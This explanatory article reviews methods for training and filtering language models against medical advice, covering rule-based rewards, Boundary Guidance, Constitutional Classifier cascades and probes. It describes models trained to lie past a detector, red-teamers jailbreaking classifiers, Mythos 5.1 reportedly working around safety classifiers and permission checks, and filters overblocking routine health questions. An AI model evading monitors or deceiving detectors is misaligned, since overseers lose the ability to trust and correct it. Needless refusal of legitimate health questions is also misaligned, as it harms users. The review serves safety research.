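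The method needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which the researchers used to improve the grading model's prompts. It also needed a strong grading model. The largest one they tried judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 43.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. With a weaker grading model, the main model refused more harmless requests.

The policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, but not medicine. People who knew it well judged the trained models:

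| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rule-based rewards had a clearly higher combined score than the model trained on human ratings, because the latter refused about 15% of safe requests. Its lead over the model trained only for helpfulness is within the margin of error on that score, but the benefit is much clearer on 790 real user prompts that OpenAI had selected as unsafe. Llama Guard 2, which was not used in training, classified 95.2% of the responses from the model trained with rule-based rewards as safe, compared with 85.7% from the helpfulness-only model.

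For medical advice, a developer could use statements such as "names a diagnosis", "recommends an action to this user", "explains the relevant facts" and "refuses a question that it could answer in general terms". The last two would lower the reward for a model that says nothing about health. To switch from IBM's definition to Google's, the developer would change which statements count and fit the weights again. Fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop in OpenAI's setting.

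### Training the main model to suit its filter

If a filter will check the responses anyway, the main model doesn't have to be safe on its own. It only has to write responses that the filter classifies correctly. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a model to get past its filter can push responses towards the threshold, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold in either direction:

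reward = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, and t is the classifier's probability that the response is unsafe. The second term gives 0.47 to a response with t = 0.03 or t = 0.97, and 0 to one with t = 0.5. It can reward clearly unsafe responses because the filter will block them.

The argument rests on a short proof. Suppose that, as t rises, the value of showing the response never increases and the value of blocking it never decreases, and that the two values are equal at the threshold. The system is then no more useful at the threshold than at any other value of t.

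Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of which were attempts to get round safeguards. They used Llama Guard 2 as the classifier in training and as the filter afterwards. GPT-4.1 then scored what the user would see, counting a blocked response as harmless and unhelpful.

| Main model | Harm score before | Harm score after | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
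| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 (not significant) |

Harm fell for every model, and helpfulness never fell significantly. The table compares each model with itself before training, so it doesn't show that distance from the threshold is a better reward than a low unsafe score.

Without the helpfulness score, the three larger models still did well, but the smallest began to refuse almost everything. With weaker classifiers, Qwen2.5-7B became less harmful but much less helpful. In another version, the researchers rewarded clearly unsafe responses to unsafe prompts and clearly safe responses to all other prompts. Harm rose for three of the four models because they learned to write more explicit harmful responses and the filter still missed some of these responses.

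That failure matters for medical advice. In the earlier back-pain example, the classifier estimated the probability of advice as 1% for disguised advice, 95% for plain advice and 10% for general information. The distance term would therefore be highest for disguised advice (0.49), followed by plain advice (0.45) and general information (0.40). The helpfulness score might not correct this, since people often like getting advice, and the formula includes that score even when the filter would block the response. A developer could remove the helpfulness reward for blocked responses by setting u to zero, but the high distance term for disguised advice is harder to fix. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method may fail when the classifier is confidently wrong.

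### When training teaches evasion

Some experiments have deliberately rewarded the main model for fooling the classifier. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) did this with a classifier that detects lies. Each of its 65,000 examples gave a chatbot background facts, a question about them, and two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicted the facts. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the facts include an embarrassing fault in the company's app.

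The detector was a linear probe on the activations of the original model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, then used it to label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. These scores imitate raters who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the chatbot with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the chatbot's responses to each prompt.

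The trained chatbots must have learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector misses. A chatbot that couldn't tell which lies would be caught would earn an average of 2(1 − r) − r, or 2 − 3r, points per lie, where r is the detector's recall. That is more than the 1 point for the truth only if recall is below a third, but the trained chatbots lied in over 85% of their responses whenever recall was below about 70 to 75%.

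Cundy and Gleave identify three conditions that decided between honesty and evasion.

The detector's recall had the largest effect on how often the chatbot lied. At 95% recall, only 8% of its responses were lies, compared with 93% at 57% recall. The change was abrupt, and a small shift in the detector's threshold could determine whether the chatbot was mostly honest. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increased recall from about 68%, in the range where chatbots lied, to about 91%, where they were mostly honest.

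When the detector's recall was near 70%, the amount of lying depended on the weight of the KL penalty. With a weight below 0.05, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed. Higher weights brought lying towards zero, as the theory of KL-penalised training predicts. At very low weights, the responses also became repetitive, until nearly all followed one template. When recall was about 91%, the penalty made much less difference.

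The third condition was whether the chatbot could try out new answers during training. The researchers repeated the training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of answer pairs instead of answers the model writes as it trains. Lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall and rose only gradually as recall fell. A model trained this way gets little information about which new answers would fool the detector.

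The dishonest chatbots' lies scored just below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90%, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, methods like DPO, and a separate detector kept out of training to check the result.

Medical advice could easily create the same incentive. If raters prefer specific advice to general information and a classifier penalises only the advice it catches, the advice it misses gets the highest reward. IBM's detector has a recall of 85% on HeAL, below the recommended 90%. The exact cut-off would probably differ for another property, though, and the researchers tested only one dataset. They also found that a more accurate reward model generally led to more lying at the same recall, because it was better at learning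 which lies had gone uncaught. More capable models could therefore need better detectors.

### Probes as rewards

Probes are attractive as rewards because they need little compute, but they carry an extra risk. If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model might improve its score by changing its activations without changing what it writes.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) avoid this by running their probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text the trained model wrote, and the probes score the copy's activations, so the trained model can change the score only by writing something different.

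The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted Google's open model Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. Probes picked out claims that were likely to be false, and the model had to maintain, withdraw or correct each one. Other probes then estimated whether a withdrawal or correction had solved the problem, and the reward was that estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, produced the labels for training the probes. A probe cost about a ninetieth as much to run as that labelling pipeline.

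The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims before correction. Correcting claims contributed 13, and placing the corrections in the text as the model wrote contributed 35, because it made the rest of the answer more accurate. For each correction, the system also drew 32 candidates and used the best. Most of the gain therefore depends on running the probes at deployment, so the result supports using probes as a filter at least as much as using them as a reward.

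Several studies have looked at whether probes still work after such training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fel and colleagues in which a probe stayed largely reliable after its score was used as a reward, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. A gradient would show how to change each activation to improve the score. Without one, training can only favour responses that scored better than others, which makes it much harder to target the probe. The same paper cites work by Nabi, in which reinforcement learning left the relevant information in the activations but changed the direction along which a probe can detect it. A developer may therefore need to retrain the probe on the new model before relying on it as a filter.

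The probe's design and training data also matter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites Gupta and Jenner's finding that probes judging each token separately become highly vulnerable, while probes that take the highest score anywhere in the text, or learn which tokens to attend to, remain robust. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained only on obedient behaviour ranked true and false answers almost exactly backwards in a model trained to answer falsely, while probes also trained on deceptive behaviour ranked them perfectly. The equivalent for medical advice would be to include disguised advice in the probe's training data from the start.

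### Whether narrow training stays narrow

A developer who trains a model to stop giving medical advice wants the rest of its behaviour to stay the same. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning change little. Sparrow scored about the same as the untrained chatbot on a broad set of exam questions, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards had no clear effect on four such benchmarks.

Other behaviour is less stable. DeepMind gave Sparrow questions that didn't contain enough information to answer. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot correctly said it didn't know 87% of the time, and afterwards this fell to 65%. The new wrong answers tended to follow stereotypes, which one of the rules forbade. The preference score may have caused this more than the rules did, since people tend to prefer an answer to "I don't know". A similar change in a health chatbot would be dangerous, because "I can't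 tell from what you've said" is often the right response.

When OpenAI first trained a model on human safety ratings, the model refused every safe request in the test set. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but too few of those with safe requests showed a low-rated refusal, so the reward model learned that refusing was nearly as good as helping. OpenAI added low-rated refusals to the data and trained the model again. A medical-advice classifier trained on too little harmless health information could similarly cause refusals across all health questions.

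In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chatbots on harmful medical advice, and the chatbots then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers found the same effect that year after training models on incorrect advice about health and other subjects. They reversed most of the effect by training the models on a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

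Those models learned to give bad advice, whereas a medical-advice classifier rewards a model for giving none, so there is no particular reason to expect the same harm if the reward works as intended. A reward that teaches the model to disguise its advice is more worrying, because the model would be learning to mislead. Nobody yet knows whether it would then mislead people about other subjects too. Cundy and Gleave tested their chatbots on new examples from the same dataset. Their results show that the chatbots lied about the facts in front of them, but not whether they had become less honest about anything else. A developer who trains against an advice classifier should therefore also test the model on questions far from medicine.

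## What deployed systems show

The best-documented narrow classifiers in production are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models. They detect detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers of a medical-advice filter could reuse much of the engineering, but few of the published numbers would apply, because medical advice is far more common and usually legitimate.

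### From written rules to training data

The training data comes from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should permit and restrict. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give an example for chemical weapons. The restricted categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The researchers turn the list into training examples in five steps:

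1. A model without safety training writes requests for every category, then writes harmful and harmless responses to each request.
2. Another language model removes any refusals.
3. The researchers translate, paraphrase and restyle the examples to add variety.
4. A model plays the attacker and writes further attempts to get round the safeguards.
5. The researchers add harmless requests and responses collected from contractors, and train the classifier on the whole collection.

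The permitted categories are essential for limiting false positives because they show the classifier where the rule stops applying. IBM's "health content without advice" label serves the same purpose. A constitution for medical advice could permit "explaining how a drug works" and restrict "recommending a dose to this user".

The first version had one classifier for the user's request and another for the response. At each token, the response classifier estimated the probability that the complete response would be harmful, and the system stopped the response if that estimate passed a threshold.

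Sharma and colleagues tested the method on two systems. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and these red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Some got harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which did not go through the human test, refused more than 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute.

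### Reading the response with the request

Some responses look harmless without the request, so for the 2026 version Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate request and response classifiers with a single exchange classifier. They used their request classifier, without special training, and gave it the response as input too. This model was larger than the old response classifier, which increased the system's compute use by 50%.

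To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front of it and passed on only the exchanges that the smaller one flagged. The average compute per exchange in such a cascade is

compute = c₁ + f × c₂

The first stage needed about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per input, the average total per input is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so any large further saving in compute had to come from the first stage.

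A cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

### How the probe is trained

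In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the main model's activations. At token t it computes

zₜ = w · xₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

where xₜ holds the activations from all the main model's layers, w the learned weights and b a learned constant, and pₜ is the probability that the exchange is harmful.

A single odd token can produce a very high score, so during training the researchers average the scores over the last 16 tokens:

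z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −3, the probe's estimated probability of harm without smoothing would be above 99.9%. Averaging all 16 scores gives −2.3, or a probability of 9%. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

Another difficulty is that each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the exchange before it is finished. In a medical version, two responses might both begin "Ibuprofen reduces inflammation", with only one going on to recommend a dose. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, although the opening contains no advice. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ), so a position with a smoothed score of 3 counts about 1,100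 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe is then barely penalised for giving the opening a low score, as long as it gives a high score once the advice arrives. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily, which is appropriate because one flag stops the whole response.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

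On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers did. The final system accordingly uses both scores for any exchange that the probe passes on:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

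An earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared ways of combining the scores of individual tokens. A probe that averaged over the whole text did worse than even the smallest separate classifier in the study. The dangerous part of a long text may be a small fraction of the whole, and the average hides it. A running average did much better. None of the classifiers in that study faced attackers targeting them directly, so the 2026 red-teaming is a more demanding test.

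### What changed between the versions

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first version and compared it with three newer systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table shows compute relative to the rebuilt first version.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Compute | Production refusals |
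|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the first version. The probe needs almost no compute and sends 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so the cascade formula gives about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

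The improvement in refusals is less impressive than the headline figure. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the new flag rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the original 0.38%. Compared with the rebuilt first version, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, and its main gain is that it uses less compute.

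The evidence on robustness rests on very few vulnerabilities. The final system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and the first version had 13 in 695,000. If the two were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers changed the rewards and half of the target questions between campaigns, and the systems guarded different models. However, testers of the later systems had more help, including sample questions and the grading criteria.

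Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found the one vulnerability after 30. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the target questions. Cunningham and colleagues are open about other failures:

- Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the rebuilt first version, after 27 hours on average, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100.
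- Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.
- The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.
- Software faults sometimes let harmful text through even when the classifier worked.

A fault in Sharma and colleagues' prototype let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, which would be more than enough text to state a drug dose.

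### When a weapons filter blocked health questions

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example closer to medicine. Anthropic sent requests flagged by its classifiers to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. It expected the safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Silicon Canals reported that the biology classifier was diverting routine questions about cancer, mRNA vaccines and mitochondria.

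Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The users affected included people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related diversions fell by about 85%.

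This is the most direct evidence from a deployed system about the boundary between ordinary health questions and what a developer wants to block. Anthropic made the improvement by describing that boundary in more detail, though it doesn't separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new data. This supports the view that much of the difficulty in classifying health text lies in defining the boundary.

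Anthropic has continued to loosen its filters:

- In September, Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the change came from a new policy that allows users to look for software vulnerabilities.
- In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. Biology blocks fell by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

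If the August and November figures are comparable, biology blocks have fallen to about a tenth of their level at launch. But the September figure shows that a company can reduce blocks by changing what it forbids as well as by classifying more accurately.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also shows how much a block rate depends on whether the company counts by trial or by turn. Anthropic ran the model with its classifiers on through 324 trials of office, shopping, data and research tasks. In 11 trials, a block led a weaker model to do some or all of the work, and in 4 more the classifiers ended the trial. Blocks therefore affected 4.6% of trials but about 0.2% of turns, because each trial took about 24 turns. A company that reports blocks per request will publish something like the per-turn rate, even though a user with a long task will notice the per-trial rate.

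A health question that the classifier wrongly flags goes to a substitute model that, by one measure, answers such questions about equally well. With classifiers on and Claude Opus 5 as the substitute, Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, while Opus 5 alone scored 67.1%. On HealthBench Professional, the scores were 74.2% and 73.4%. Still, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of blocked requests (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

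### What carries over to medical advice

IBM has deployed a detector for health advice. Cheng and colleagues report that it runs in an internal suite of filters, which IBM has built into a product and uses in several real applications. They think their method of generating data is especially suited to detecting advice, including legal and financial advice, where a detector has to separate advice from other text on the same subject.

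The detector flagged 3.0% of IBM's production texts, 60 times Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%. Most of the IBM flags were wrong. A better detector would raise fewer false alarms, but if a chatbot gave medical advice in 2% of its responses, even a perfect medical-advice filter would flag 2%. Anthropic's rate can be so low only because people rarely ask for help with weapons.

Because the classifier correctly flags so many responses, the developer has to plan what users will see instead. Refusing one response in 50 would annoy people, especially when the request was reasonable. Switching to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, wouldn't work either, since the weaker model would also give medical advice, and perhaps worse advice. Rewriting the response to keep the general information seems more suitable.

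Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A developer could make similar exceptions to a medical advice filter, such as switching it off for a hospital's doctors. This is easier with a separate classifier than with a main model trained never to give medical advice.

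Cascades should transfer well to a general chatbot. OpenAI's biology system and Anthropic's cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1 both start by checking only the subject, and medicine is an easy subject to recognise. About 7% of IBM's production texts concerned health. If a first stage passed on exactly those, and needed a third as much compute per text as the second stage, the cascade would use 0.33 + 0.07 = 0.40 times the compute of running the second stage on every text.

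The same cascade would use more compute than the second stage alone on a chatbot that people mainly ask about health. If the first stage passed on 90% of traffic, the total would be 0.33 + 0.90 = 1.23 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. Using a probe as the first stage would avoid that extra compute but could save at most a tenth.

The probe might also need to average its scores over fewer tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging over about 16 tokens worked best for weapons, but the best length for advice may differ, because useful help with a weapon takes many sentences and "take two tablets" takes only a few tokens. If four tokens of advice score 4 and the twelve before them score −3, the average is −1.25, which corresponds to a probability of only 22%. The tokens that follow might score highly too, since the main model's activations depend on what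 it has already written, but the developer would have to test this.

Long red-teaming campaigns would be less useful, since people seeking medical advice rarely disguise their requests. Testers would do better to label ordinary health conversations near the classifier's boundary. The main exception is when the model being filtered has learned to get past the classifier. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. Together with some related incidents, these made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

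### What a flag rate leaves out

A production flag rate combines catches and false alarms. With p as the base rate, r as the recall and f as the false positive rate,

flag rate = pr + (1 − p)f

For weapons, p is so small that nearly all flags are false alarms, so the flag rate is a good estimate of f but provides no information about r. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero and miss every harmful exchange.

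For medical advice, the flag rate doesn't even reveal the false positive rate. The table compares IBM's test with two invented filters that have the same flag rate:

| | Base rate | Recall | Flag rate | Flags that are right | Responses with missed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's test | 0.16% | 100% (8 of 8) | 3.0% | 5% | None found |
| Accurate filter | 3.5% | 85% | 3.0% | 99% | 0.5% |
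| Poor filter | 20% | 15% | 3.0% | 100% | 17% |

The poor filter might look excellent to its developer, because nobody would complain about a wrongly blocked answer and every flag a reviewer checked would be correct. But one response in six would contain advice the filter had missed.

Complaints make this worse because almost all of them come from users whose questions were wrongly diverted. Someone who asks for a dose and gets one has no reason to report that the classifier missed it. When Fable 5 diverted questions about cancer, users noticed at once, and Anthropic fixed most of the problem within two months.

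A fall in blocks is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that the classifier raises fewer false alarms or that it misses more harm. To tell which, a developer needs to test the classifier on examples known to be harmful. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no recall figure. For cybersecurity, its system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of recall on harmful examples. This is reassuring about the kinds of harm in the test, but it doesn't show how often the classifiers miss harder examples.

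For its tests on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic used its monitoring probes to sample real traffic, and a language model then graded the samples. The tests therefore excluded any request the probes overlooked. If the deployed filter starts with a similar probe, the tests will tend to leave out the requests that the filter misses.

A random sample of accepted responses avoids this problem, and it is much more practical for medical advice than for weapons. If 0.36% of accepted responses contain medical advice, as in the earlier example, reading 3,000 of them would find about 11 misses, enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. For weapons, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no misses.
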